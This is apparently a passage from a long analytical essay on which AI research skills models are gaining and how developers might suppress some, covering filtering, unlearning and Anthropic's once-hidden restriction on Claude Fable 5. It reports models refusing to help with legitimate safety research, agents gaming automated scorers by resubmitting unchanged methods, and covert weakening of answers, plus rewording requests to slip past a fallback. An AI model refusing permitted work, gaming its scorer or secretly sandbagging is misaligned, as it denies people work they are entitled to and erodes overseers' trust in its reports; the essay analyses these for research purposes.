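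With only 92 pairs, a model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so the ranking of models means little. Fable 5 got 69 percent right on the 74 pairs that answered different research questions, which implies that it got only about 4 of the other 18 right, worse than chance. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how closely each one answers it. A specific bias like this may be easier to correct than generally poor judgement.

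The benchmark measures agreement with researchers, who could be wrong. Before the discussions, the researchers agreed with each other only 53 percent of the time. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because one person had misread the proposal.

Judgement before an experiment matters more when agents can run hundreds of experiments. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn that agents without a reliable way to reject unsound ideas will apply flawed methods on a larger scale. Choosing the question may be a separate skill from designing the study. Hall and Myers (2026) found in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that the newest models designed better political economy studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

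### Can models design evaluations?

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's tests. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. On tasks with checkable answers, the best public models now have a time horizon of 27 hours, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. These models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried METR's coding and optimization tasks.

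The results for designing evaluations were much weaker. METR asked models to invent new AI evaluations, which its researchers then scored. They found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes coverage by MIT Technology Review. Models again did worse than people when asked to score philosophical arguments.

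But models are getting better at this too. A year earlier, METR placed the best models' evaluation designs "clearly below the bar", and it now calls those of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". Presumably, a design can pass even if nobody at METR would use it. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish, so any estimate of when models will design useful evaluations would be mostly a guess.

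### Safety research with a score

Models do far better when people have already built the evaluation. In April 2026, Anthropic tested this on weak-to-strong supervision, a stand-in for the problem of people supervising AI that is more capable than they are. A weak model teaches a stronger one, and researchers measure how much of the stronger model's ability survives the bad teaching:

performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's best possible score − teacher's score)

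If the teacher scores 60 and the student could reach 80 with perfect teaching, a student that reaches 70 has recovered half the gap.

Anthropic reported that two of its researchers spent seven days improving four of the most promising published methods and recovered 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days and recovered 0.97. Each copy had its own workspace and a deliberately vague starting direction, and they shared a forum and an automatic scorer. Their work cost about $18,000, or $22 per hour of agent work. In the example above, the human methods would bring the student to 64.6, and Claude's would bring it to 79.4.

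That result came from one dataset and two small models. On new data, the best method recovered 0.94 in math but only 0.47 in coding, which was still double the human result, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). The Decoder reported that the gain disappeared when Anthropic tried the method in production. The agents also cheated in ways the researchers hadn't anticipated. Even so, Anthropic concluded that automated research is already practical on problems where a program can grade the outcome, and that designing evaluations is becoming the bottleneck. The first claim needs qualifying, because a good score on a small test problem may not carry over to a real model.

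A larger experiment in August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), dealt with this more carefully. It covered ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception, flattery and giving in to disguised harmful requests. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier work, proposed a training method, wrote it up as a short paper and trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program then scored the result on three to five safety benchmarks.

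The score was the geometric mean, across benchmarks, of the share of the gap to perfect behavior that the method closed. If a method closes 80 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and 10 percent on a third, the ordinary average is 57 percent, but the geometric mean is 40 percent, so an agent can't do well by ignoring a hard benchmark. The program also rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions.

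The best methods closed between 26 percent (for flattery) and 96 percent (for exploiting a badly specified goal) of the gap. They also helped on a benchmark that the agents never saw and on models up to 4.7 times larger. When Chen and colleagues let agents optimize only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalize.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures that people worked on, taking 6.4 hours on average. Running five agents for 6.4 hours at $4 an hour each would cost about $130 in model use, plus GPU time, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of a researcher's time.

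The comparison was harsh on the researchers because they couldn't test and revise their ideas. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both raised the score and passed the check on general ability. A researcher would normally discover such a problem on the first run and fix it. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score would be about 5 points too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and treat the result as evidence for a division of labor in which agents find promising methods and people refine them.

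Before the agents started, people had also chosen the failures, validated the benchmarks, kept one hidden for the final test and written the rules against cheating. A monitor still caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. On problems like these, human judgement mattered mainly in building the test. Chen and colleagues found that agents given a human-written idea to start from did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

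The agents mostly relied on well-known approaches. For flattery, 98 percent of their methods trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, as an earlier paper had done. That was enough here, but relying on known approaches could hold the agents back on a problem without an established literature.

The final experiment was closer to real development. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, and could only create training data. It closed 65 percent of the safety gap, compared with 72 percent for Anthropic's full alignment training of the released Opus 4.8. Its best dataset had only about 2,400 examples. These percentages make the two results look closer than they are, because Sonnet 5 was targeting the ten failures that the test measured, whereas Anthropic's training has to cover much more.

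### Why speed and loss targets may come first

The common explanation for this uneven progress is that reinforcement learning needs scores. Developers can easily score kernels by speed and small language models by loss. According to Newsroom America, the choice of a new research direction is harder to score because success may be ill-defined or take months to confirm. Baig and colleagues make the same point about safety research, which often involves forecasting risks from systems that don't exist yet.

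As a rough calculation, suppose training needs a million scored attempts. If timing a kernel takes ten seconds on a chip that rents for $3 an hour, a million tests cost about $8,000. If comparing two research proposals takes half an hour of a researcher's time at $150 an hour, a million comparisons cost $75 million.

Disagreement between judges raises the cost less. If two researchers agree on 77 percent of pairs and make independent mistakes, each is right about 87 percent of the time, and training needs a little under twice as many labels as it would with a perfect judge. A developer could save money by training a model to score pairs as the researchers do. But reinforcement learning would then reward any output the model wrongly scored highly, and such errors would be easy to exploit because today's models don't agree with researchers often enough.

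If this explanation is right, models will get good at kernels and training speed before they get good at the judgement that safety research lacks. The evidence supports part of this prediction. The largest recent gains have come on tasks with clear scores, but the division between scored and unscored tasks doesn't match the division between capabilities and safety.

The two alignment experiments show that solutions to some safety problems can be checked, at least once someone has built the benchmarks. Resistance to disguised harmful requests is about as easy to score as many coding tasks. Meanwhile, METR tentatively thinks that a significant part of real AI research has sparser and more expensive feedback than evaluations usually provide. It expects such research to depend more on foresight, prediction and creating one's own feedback. Finding another idea as important as the transformer would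 take much of all three. Poor judgement in models therefore holds back capabilities research too, though that research has more routine, scorable work for them to do.

Automatic scoring may also exaggerate how good models are at engineering. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents' measured performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of using an automatic score. Part of the apparent gap between models' engineering skill and their judgement could come from this difference in scoring.

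Judgement may also improve faster than the explanation predicts. METR's ratings of models' evaluation design rose within a year. According to an analysis that Hall and Myers mention, AI's "experimental research taste" has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds an expert baseline. That is hard to reconcile with TASTE unless the two measure different things, which is quite possible. For instance, running an experiment gives an automatic score for predictions of its result, but not for judgements about whether it was worth running.

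### What a shaped model has to keep

The guesses in the earlier scoring tables leave about 30 percent of a capabilities team's time and 70 percent of a safety team's unaccounted for. The next table divides up that remaining time, and its figures are also guesses. In this table k varies, because models help much more with ordinary coding than with judgement.

| Skill | Share of work, capabilities and safety | k | Speed lost without it |
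|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding, debugging and small training runs | 15 and 35 percent | 5 | 12 and 28 percent |
| Designing evaluations and checking results | 10 and 20 percent | 1.5 | 3 and 7 percent |
| Choosing questions and arguing about them | 5 and 15 percent | 1.1 | 0.5 and 1.4 percent |

Safety teams lose more in every row of the table, so a shaped model has to keep all three skills. Ordinary engineering matters most at present, because a model that couldn't fine-tune a small model would have been useless in both alignment experiments, however well it could argue about deception.

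Those experiments also depended on the ability to improve a score through repeated trials, which the speedrun tests. A developer that trained a model to be bad at this in general would lose the agents that reduced deception as well as the ones that speed up pretraining. To avoid this, shaping would have to target narrower subjects, such as kernels or the design of optimizers for large runs. Most of the August experiment used one GPU for half an hour at a time, so it needed little of the large-scale engineering that shaping would naturally target.

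Judgement, in the bottom row, has a small effect only because models are still bad at it. If models made work that requires judgement five times faster, losing the skill would slow safety teams by 12 percent and capabilities teams by 4 percent. This is a reason to strengthen models' judgement, provided the guessed shares are roughly right. If METR is correct that capabilities research relies heavily on judgement, the share could be as high for capabilities teams as for safety teams, and better judgement would help both equally.

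A model shaped for safety research must also be willing to do it. The UK AI Security Institute tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research when working as coding assistants inside an AI company. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage, but an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 and the released Sonnet 4.5 frequently refused to take part in safety research. Work on deception or planted flaws can look harmful out of context, so a model that has learned to avoid suspicious research might refuse to help safety researchers even though it has the skills they need.

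## Changing what a model learns

To build a model that has good research judgement but writes kernels poorly, a developer could remove documents before pretraining, confine some of what the model learns to parameters that can be deleted later, choose which tasks go into reinforcement learning, or try to remove a skill after training. Most of the evidence on these methods comes from attempts to remove knowledge of medicine, pathogens and weapons, and much of it may not apply to engineering.

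### Filtering documents before pretraining

Engineers filter pretraining data with the same kind of classifier that finds educational web pages, but they use it to discard documents that score above a threshold for the unwanted subject. A stricter threshold removes more unwanted text but also more harmless text. The filter is hard to change later because engineers would have to pretrain the model again.

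Anthropic tried this on information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, trained pairs of models from scratch on the same number of documents, with and without the filter, and tested them on four-option questions about hazardous science. Filtering lowered the score from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. A model that guessed every answer would score 25 percent, so only the part above 25 reflects knowledge:

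share of knowledge left = (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 = 0.67

If a model knows some answers and guesses the rest, the unfiltered model knew the answers to 11.6 percent of the questions and the filtered one 7.7 percent, so filtering removed about a third of the dangerous knowledge. Given the measurement error in the two scores, the true cut could easily be anywhere from 28 to 39 percent. The filter caused no significant loss in code, prose or general knowledge, and the results in mathematics were noisy. But the unfiltered model had little dangerous knowledge to lose, and training on documents about nerve agents does little to improve a model's programming.

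It was also hard to predict which filter would work. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions was the most accurate classifier on artificial test documents. But when the team added it as a second step after a smaller classifier, the resulting models did slightly better on the weapons questions than models trained without a filter. The smaller classifier worked better alone, perhaps because real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents on which Sonnet did well.

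In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data filtered to remove documents that might teach dangerous biology. They flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list drawn from biology papers. Their strong filter removed all the flagged documents, 8 to 9 percent of the total. For the last 50 billion tokens of training, a weaker version used a small classifier to restore the flagged documents it judged harmless, which cut the share removed at that stage from 9.4 to 5 percent. Filtering took a day and a half on 80 GPUs, less than 1 percent of the compute used for training.

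Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on the biology questions in the benchmark that Anthropic had used, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder test in which the model had to judge each answer separately. The filtered models scored close to chance on this harder test and about as well as an unfiltered model on general knowledge.

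The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of biology text, more than ten times as much as methods applied after pretraining could withstand. However, that attack took only 17 hours on two GPUs, or about $100 of computing at $3 per GPU-hour. Resisting it is useful against a small group with a downloaded model. But a filter that removes kernel-writing skill is supposed to slow frontier AI companies, and one of those could spend a million times as much on retraining.

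Filtering failed when someone gave the model the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 biology questions from scientific abstracts. The filtered models did well when they could read the abstract that contained the answer.

### Filtering single words

Useful and unwanted text often appear in the same document. An article about growing vegetables in water may mention salmonella in one sentence, and a document filter has to keep or discard the whole article. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) instead filtered individual tokens to try to remove a model's medical knowledge while keeping its knowledge of biology.

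To find the medical tokens, they picked out the features for medical topics in a sparse autoencoder that other researchers had built for an existing model. They labeled tokens that strongly activated those features, then trained a small classifier on the labels and used it to label the whole dataset. In one version, the new model could read medical tokens, but its predictions of them didn't count toward the training loss. In the other, a placeholder replaced the medical tokens.

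The placeholder worked better. With it, the largest model, at 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. When whole documents were removed instead, the equivalent figure was about 1/30. Both effects grew with model size. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, did slightly worse in biology and showed no measurable loss in other subjects.

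Filtering depends on good labels. Even the best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11 percent of tokens, and when Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped a few more labels, filtering became much less effective. A stricter threshold can compensate for a poor classifier, but it leaves the model less text to learn everything else from.

### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, tolerates more labeling mistakes. It lets the model learn the unwanted subject, but mostly in a part of the network that engineers can delete.

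In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a version called Selective Gradient Masking. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and a small fraction of the other units for the unwanted subject. When text had an "unwanted" label, the method set the gradients of all other parameters to zero, so only the reserved ones changed. When text had a "safe" label, it switched the reserved parameters off, so the rest of the network learned to work without them. Text without a confident label trained all the parameters. After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero.

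The first test of the method used a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. A fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, had no label. With the reserved parameters deleted, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 tokens of it, so less than 1 percent of what the unlabeled text could have taught had leaked into the rest of the network. With ordinary filtering, all of it would have leaked, because the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses.

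The likely reason is that the labeled Spanish text trains the reserved parameters first. The model then relies mostly on those parameters to predict Spanish, so unlabeled Spanish mostly changes them too. Shilov and colleagues measured the gradients and found this pattern. Leakage also fell as the models grew, though the largest model compared had only 64 million parameters.

The researchers also trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, using Wikipedia's own topic labels. Some biology appeared in articles with other labels, such as medicine or chemistry. At any level of general ability, Selective Gradient Masking left the model worse at biology than filtering did. It needed 5 or 6 percent more compute than ordinary training to reach the same general ability.

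*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended gradient routing to several subjects. Its method, GRAM, gives every layer a small module for each subject. The developer can switch each module on or off, so one training run with four modules gives 16 possible models. Filtering needs a separate run for each combination. The researchers trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for specialized code.

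The GRAM results are compute ratios. A ratio of 0.6 on virology means the model predicts virology papers as well as a standard model did after 60 percent of its training. When only half of the data was labeled, GRAM with its modules switched off had an average ratio of 0.60 on the four subjects and 0.96 on everything else. Filtering only reduced the ratio on the four subjects to 0.85. These effects are much smaller than a 7,000-fold slowdown, but the two teams used different baselines. The four subjects also made up just 1 percent of GRAM's training text, which limited how much even the standard model learned about them.

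GRAM also has a setting for how often text on a removable subject may change the main network. In a test on children's stories sorted by topic, never allowing this gave ratios of 0.69 on the removed topics and 0.90 on the main body of stories, while always allowing it gave 0.89 and 0.97. The main network improved partly by learning things that also helped with the removed topics.

Shilov and colleagues count it as an advantage that one training run can produce a full model for trusted users and a reduced one for everyone else. But if the removable part held kernel-writing skill, the developer would probably be the first trusted user, so its own capabilities research wouldn't slow down.

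### Facts and skills

These experiments mostly tested how well a model predicts text or answers questions about a subject. O'Brien and colleagues noticed that filtering works on that kind of knowledge but has worked poorly against toxic language and willingness to help with harmful requests. They suspect this is because precise facts come from a small share of documents, so filtering can remove them, while a model can learn to be rude from almost any text.

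Writing kernels is somewhere in between. It takes some precise facts, such as how much memory a chip has or what an instruction does, most of which are in a few manuals. The rest is general programming, arithmetic and the habit of measuring before changing anything. The main ideas behind FlashAttention are that moving data is slow and that e^(a+b) = e^a × e^b, and no filter could remove either from a useful model.

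Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their classifier finds tokens about medicine, which may not be the tokens that make a model better at medicine. The difference could be large for kernels. A filter could easily find code that mentions GPUs, but ordinary C++ and linear algebra might contribute more to a model's skill at writing kernels. Models can also learn from small amounts of text. GPT-2, an early language model trained on English pages, learned basic French from the occasional quoted phrase.

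GRAM's tests on children's stories give a rough idea of how much a model learns about a subject from related text. A filtered model that had never trained on stories about deadlines still predicted them as well as the standard model did after 65 percent of its training. Roland and colleagues think small models improve on any subject mainly by learning general language, and that subject-specific learning matters more as models grow. That would explain why removal works better in larger models. Larger size might not help much with removing knowledge of kernels, because a larger model also learns more from its other code.

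Of these trials, the Lisp one comes closest to testing an engineering skill. The training data for the 800-million-parameter model had 40 million tokens of Lisp and 60 times as much code in other languages, which covers the same loops, functions and data structures. Removing the Lisp module could therefore remove the model's knowledge of Lisp's unusual syntax and libraries but leave most of its programming ability. The team measured how well the model predicted code, so the result doesn't show whether the model could still write a working program if given a Lisp manual.

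Engineers normally write kernels with the documentation open, and coding agents can do the same. They have little choice with a new chip such as the MI455X, since a model's training data may contain hardly any code for the chip's instruction set. Filtering failed in *Deep Ignorance* under the same condition, when the model had the relevant information in its context. A model can also test its code. A compiler or a timing test exposes a bad kernel within seconds, whereas only a laboratory or a good source can correct a misremembered fact about a virus.

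Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, warn more generally that a model may rebuild removed knowledge by combining what remains. They argue that removal is still useful, because even imperfect removal makes an ability harder to recover and so stops people with limited resources. I find this convincing for weapons, but with kernels, a large AI company can overcome the added difficulty more easily than a safety nonprofit can.

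A partial loss would also have a small effect. By the earlier guesses, completely removing AI's kernel-writing skill would reduce a capabilities team's speed by 8 percent. If filtering only cut AI's speedup on kernels from five times to three, the team's speed would fall by 1.4 percent.

According to ITPro, Anthropic "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" cybersecurity ability while training Claude Opus 4.7, a commercial model. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of the model's documentation, says the model is about as good as Opus 4.6 at cybersecurity and more capable overall. Opus 4.7 also did well on Anthropic's kernel task. These results suggest that training can hold back one coding skill while others improve, but they could also have occurred because the rest of the new training did little for cybersecurity. Telling the two explanations apart would require comparing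 Opus 4.7 with an otherwise identical model trained without the efforts to reduce that ability.

### Leaving tasks out of reinforcement learning

A milder choice is to leave the pretrained model alone and avoid strengthening the unwanted skill afterwards. Without kernel tasks in reinforcement learning, the model gets no direct practice at measuring a kernel, finding the bottleneck and trying again. A developer following this approach might change the mix of tasks like this:

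| Task | Choice | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up kernels | Leave out | Other coding tasks may teach much of the skill anyway |
| Training a small model faster, as in the speedrun | Leave out | The model gets less practice at improving a score by trial and error |
| Ordinary debugging and small training runs | Keep | Capabilities teams benefit too |
| Reducing deception or flattery without harming ability | Add | The same trial-and-error skill can speed up pretraining |
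| Predicting results and criticizing experiments | Add | Capabilities teams can use better judgement to choose ideas |

Recent models have improved unevenly, which suggests that the choice of training tasks affects which skills improve. Mythos 5.1 improved at the speedrun, possibly because Anthropic had trained it on similar tasks, while its judgement stayed below expert level. Mythos 5 improved at kernel tasks but not at diagnosing faults. Neither case is a controlled experiment, but both would be surprising if training on one engineering task improved all the others equally.

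However, leaving tasks out of training doesn't remove the skill. Suppose that without this practice a model writes a correct, fast kernel in only one attempt out of 50. Someone who runs 150 attempts and times each one has a 95 percent chance of getting at least one good kernel. The automatic test that makes kernels easy to train on also lets users find the best attempt. They would pay for more attempts and more GPU time, which would matter most to a team already short of compute. A company that has its own model, or uses one with downloadable parameters, could also train it on the missing kernel tasks.

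### What it would cost the developer

Few of a developer's customers write kernels, so most wouldn't notice if the model lost this skill. Those who write kernels could switch to a rival, and a lower score on coding benchmarks might put off other customers who never needed the skill.

The developer itself might lose the most. Without AI help, moving a model to new chips might take 24 engineers four months. At $500,000 a year each, their salaries would total $4 million, but if 100,000 chips that rent for $3 an hour went unused for those four months, the lost computing would be worth about $860 million. This is an extreme case, because a sensible company would start the work before all its chips arrived. Even so, a week's delay would cost about $50 million.

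Slower kernels also make every answer more expensive. If a company's kernels ran at 90 percent of their potential speed, it would need about 11 percent more chip time for the same work. The developer could avoid these drawbacks by training a model to write kernels and using it only internally, but its capabilities researchers could then still use the skill, as they could with a removable module.

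Leaving out the speedrun tasks might do less commercial harm, because a company that sells access to its model doesn't need customers to be able to pretrain language models quickly. But if those tasks also teach the model to keep working through long experiments, leaving them out could make it worse at work that customers do pay for. To find out, a developer would have to train one version with the tasks and one without.

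### Training research judgement instead

Adding judgement tasks is commercially easier because customers want good judgement. The problem is finding something to score. One source is experiments that people have already run. A developer can hide the result, ask the model for the probability that a new method beats the old one, and penalize it by

penalty = (stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the method wins and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80 percent gets a penalty of 0.04 if the method wins and 0.64 if it loses. If methods of this kind really win 80 percent of the time, the average penalty is 0.16, and any other forecast does worse on average. The model can't gain by sounding more certain than it is.

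AI companies have many unpublished results that could provide such tasks. Published results are less useful because the model may remember them. The method also teaches a limited kind of judgement, since people had already decided each experiment was worth running. A model could become excellent at predicting which optimizer will perform best without learning how to tell whether a test for deception measures deception.

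A developer could train that second ability by adding flaws to good studies. For example, it could take a sound comparison of two safety methods, give one method 30 times as much tuning, and reward the model for noticing. The developer knows the flaw in advance, so a program can score the model's answer. But the model might learn to recognize the kinds of flaw that people plant and miss the ones that occur by accident.

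Expert ratings would cover the choice of questions better. At the earlier price of $75 each, 10,000 comparisons of research proposals would cost $750,000, which a large company can easily afford. Getting good ratings would be harder. The researchers who gave ratings for the *TASTE* benchmark often disagreed until they had discussed them, so a developer would need to pay for the discussions too.

Evidence that training can improve judgement is indirect. Newer models design better evaluations than older ones, so judgement improves as models do. To show that a developer can improve judgement separately, someone would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with added judgement tasks, and compare them. The most promising target may be the bias that Baig and colleagues found towards proposals that closely match the question. A few thousand examples in which the closest match is the worse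 study might correct this bias.

### Unlearning a skill afterwards

If a finished model still has an unwanted skill, the developer can try to remove it by unlearning. A common method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), fine-tunes the model so that text on the unwanted subject produces activations close to a random direction, while keeping the activations for other text as they were. Unlearning takes far less compute than pretraining, and the developer doesn't have to decide in advance what to remove.

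Unlearned knowledge is easy to restore. In the Wikipedia experiment, Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as a model trained normally.

| How they removed biology | Biology tokens needed to relearn it |
|---|---|
| RMU after training | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
| Also filtering out medicine, chemistry and the environment | 92 million |
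| Selective Gradient Masking | 92 million |

Roland and colleagues found the same weakness in a method that makes a model as unsure as possible about the next token in unwanted text. On children's stories, brief fine-tuning raised that method's compute ratio for the removed topics from 0.84 to 0.98, an almost complete recovery, while GRAM's rose from 0.77 to 0.86. Siddiqui and colleagues describe this as the difference between suppressing an ability and removing it, and warn that many tests don't distinguish the two.

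Suppression might be enough for a model that customers can reach only through the developer's servers, since they can't freely retrain it. Unlike filtering, an unlearning method called circuit breaking stopped the models in *Deep Ignorance* from using the abstracts that contained the answers. Circuit breaking pushes the activations for unwanted text away from their original direction, and a similar method might stop a model from using a kernel manual. But fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, so a developer would have to apply it after all other training. O'Brien and colleagues also found that none of the defenses they tested, alone or combined, held up when a model was fine-tuned on biology and then asked a question with the answer supplied.

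Training a new model from scratch to imitate the unlearned one can make unlearning last longer, but it requires another full training run. Rathi and Radford cite 2025 work by Lee and colleagues in which such a model matched one trained only on harmless data.

The main danger of unlearning kernel writing is that the model could also get worse at writing other code. The unwanted examples would be programs, and a model probably processes them with much of the same machinery as any other program. If unlearning also destroyed ordinary coding ability, capabilities teams would lose 20 percent of their speed and safety teams 29 percent, by the earlier guesses.

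## Restricting what a model will help with

A developer can also leave a skill in the model and limit which requests the model will use it for. This needs no new training run, the developer can change the rules within days, and its own staff can keep using the full model. The main real-world example is Anthropic's restriction on Claude Fable 5, which began in June 2026 and is still in force in a different form.

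### The hidden version

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026, and gave a small group of vetted partners the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, under the name Mythos 5. Users got a notice when Fable's safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry took effect, but not when its safeguard for AI development did. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, by the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert, quotes the original system card on this safeguard. Fable would still answer requests aimed at frontier model development, such as building pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure or AI chips, but Anthropic would "limit Claude's effectiveness" on them.

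The card named three methods as examples. One of them, prompt modification, changes the text the model reads. Before passing on a question about a training run, the company's software might add an instruction to keep the answer general.

A steering vector changes the model's activations instead. To find one, researchers can run the model on two sets of examples, such as vague and detailed engineering advice, and subtract the average activations for the second set from those for the first. While the model writes an answer, the software adds a multiple of that difference, v, at a chosen layer:

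new activations = old activations + α × v

A small α makes the advice a little vaguer, and a very large α makes the text incoherent. In the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model, v is only 8,192 numbers, so steering adds almost no computation.

Safety researchers often use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small adapter, on large test models. A common version adds the product of two thin matrices to a large one. A matrix of 8,192 by 8,192 has 67 million parameters, while two thin matrices of width 16 together have 262,000, or 0.4 percent as many. A developer could train the adapter on deliberately mediocre answers and switch it on only for certain requests. All of these methods leave the skill in the model, unlike filtering or unlearning.

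Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic expected the restriction to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic and fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations. Together, these figures suggest a concentrated effect. If the affected organizations sent a typical amount of traffic, at least 30 percent of their requests would get weakened answers. The share would be lower if they were unusually heavy users.

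### The reversal

Researchers and developers began complaining within hours. Late on June 10, Anthropic announced that it would make the restriction visible, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. In Goldman's (2026) *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, a spokesperson apologized and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff." The next day, Anthropic rewrote the system card to say that flagged requests would go to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and that users would see when this happened. Fable's biology and cybersecurity safeguards already used this arrangement, called a fallback.

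Anthropic therefore ended the secrecy within 48 hours but kept the restriction. Willison welcomed the change but thought it would be much better to drop this whole category of refusals.

### Safety and competition

Anthropic said it worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards, though it was unsure how serious the risk was. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models. Enforcing the ban with software would stop the companies most willing to ignore the terms. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic later described foreign adversaries as the main target, since contracts and account bans hardly affect them.

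The stated reason doesn't fit the restriction very well. If careless developers are the danger, careful ones should get more help, but the software blocks both groups. Some of Anthropic's documents also use commercial terms. A heading in the system card calls the original measures "competitive use safeguards", and Anthropic's developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, defines the blocked category as requests that could help develop competing AI models. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic probably had both motives and that both are legitimate. A commenter on the post suggested a third motive, that Anthropic had probably trained Fable on internal documents and didn't want it to reveal trade secrets. That is a guess, but it would explain why the restriction covers exactly the work that Anthropic does itself.

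Mowshowitz also noticed a tension within the system card. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was nowhere near replacing its senior researchers and hadn't caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress, yet it considered the model helpful enough to keep from rivals. Both can be true, because a model can be very useful to a rival long before it doubles anyone's pace. But then the threshold Anthropic uses for its own risk assessment is too high to show when AI starts to matter for the race between companies.

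Lambert accepted the visible safeguards for biology and cybersecurity and objected mainly to the secrecy. In the essay, Lambert asked why Anthropic didn't simply have a classifier downgrade AI research requests, which is roughly what the company did the next day. The change didn't address Lambert's other objection, that researchers outside the big labs help the public understand AI but had no say in a rule that affects their work.

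Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, was more concerned about the politics. In a post that Goldman quotes, he argued that "secret sabotage" greatly strengthened the case of people who think AI safety is an excuse for monopoly. If he is right, the restriction could have made other safety measures harder to pass, regardless of its effect on the pace of research.

The software developer Jonathon Ready makes a more practical complaint in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026), which describes building a small travel app that uses a ranking model Ready trained. Ordinary companies now do work that only AI labs did five years ago, and Anthropic had given examples of frontier development without saying what separates it from other work. If Claude gave bad advice about the ranking model, Ready couldn't tell whether Claude had made a mistake, the problem was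 impossible or a hidden rule had taken effect.

Secrecy creates a similar problem for safety testing. The system card lists "undermining R&D within other high-resource AI developers" among the ways a misaligned model could do harm. Evaluators look for that kind of sabotage by checking whether a model gives worse help than it could. If they had caught Fable doing this while the restriction was hidden, they would have had no way to know whether Anthropic or the model was responsible.

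### Why hide it at all?

Mowshowitz called the secrecy a serious mistake but thought there was a sensible reason for it. If the fallback is visible, people can see which requests trigger it and keep rewording a request until it gets through. The developer then has to block a wider range of requests, including many harmless ones, than a hidden restriction would require.

If each new wording has an independent 10 percent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 22 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9²², or about 90 percent. With a visible fallback, the user can tell which wording got through. Anthropic now charges for blocked requests in this category, even when they produce no answer, to make such probing more expensive. But at Fable 5.2's price of $8 per million input tokens, 22 requests of 10,000 tokens cost $1.76 in total, which won't deter an AI company.

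Mowshowitz still thought the hidden version was worse overall, because people would lose trust in answers that had not been weakened. If users suspect sabotage in 3 percent of requests when it affects only 0.03 percent, they suspect a hundred answers for every one that was weakened. Openly downgrading ten times as many requests to Opus would do less damage, since those users would still get a good answer.

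A hidden restriction is also harder to detect in some kinds of work than in others. An engineer would soon notice a weakened kernel by timing it, but someone who asks a model whether an experiment tests for deception has no similar way to check the answer. If the hidden restriction had affected a safety researcher by mistake, the researcher would often have taken longer to notice than the kernel engineer it was meant for.

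### How the restriction works now

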